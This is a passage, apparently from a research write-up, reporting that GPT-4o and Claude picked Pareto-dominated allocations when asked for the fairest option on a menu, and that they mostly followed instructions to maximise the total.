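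For people who use a model to divide goods, the more immediate concern is the instruction they give it. Asking for the fairest option on a menu led GPT-4o and Claude to pick allocations that were worse for everyone. A user could instead ask for the fairest allocation among those that no other allocation dominates, which would exclude (35, 35) but still allow (45, 40 + 25). The models could at least follow simpler instructions about efficiency. When told to maximise the total in the two-person problem, they did so in 88 to 100 percent of responses.
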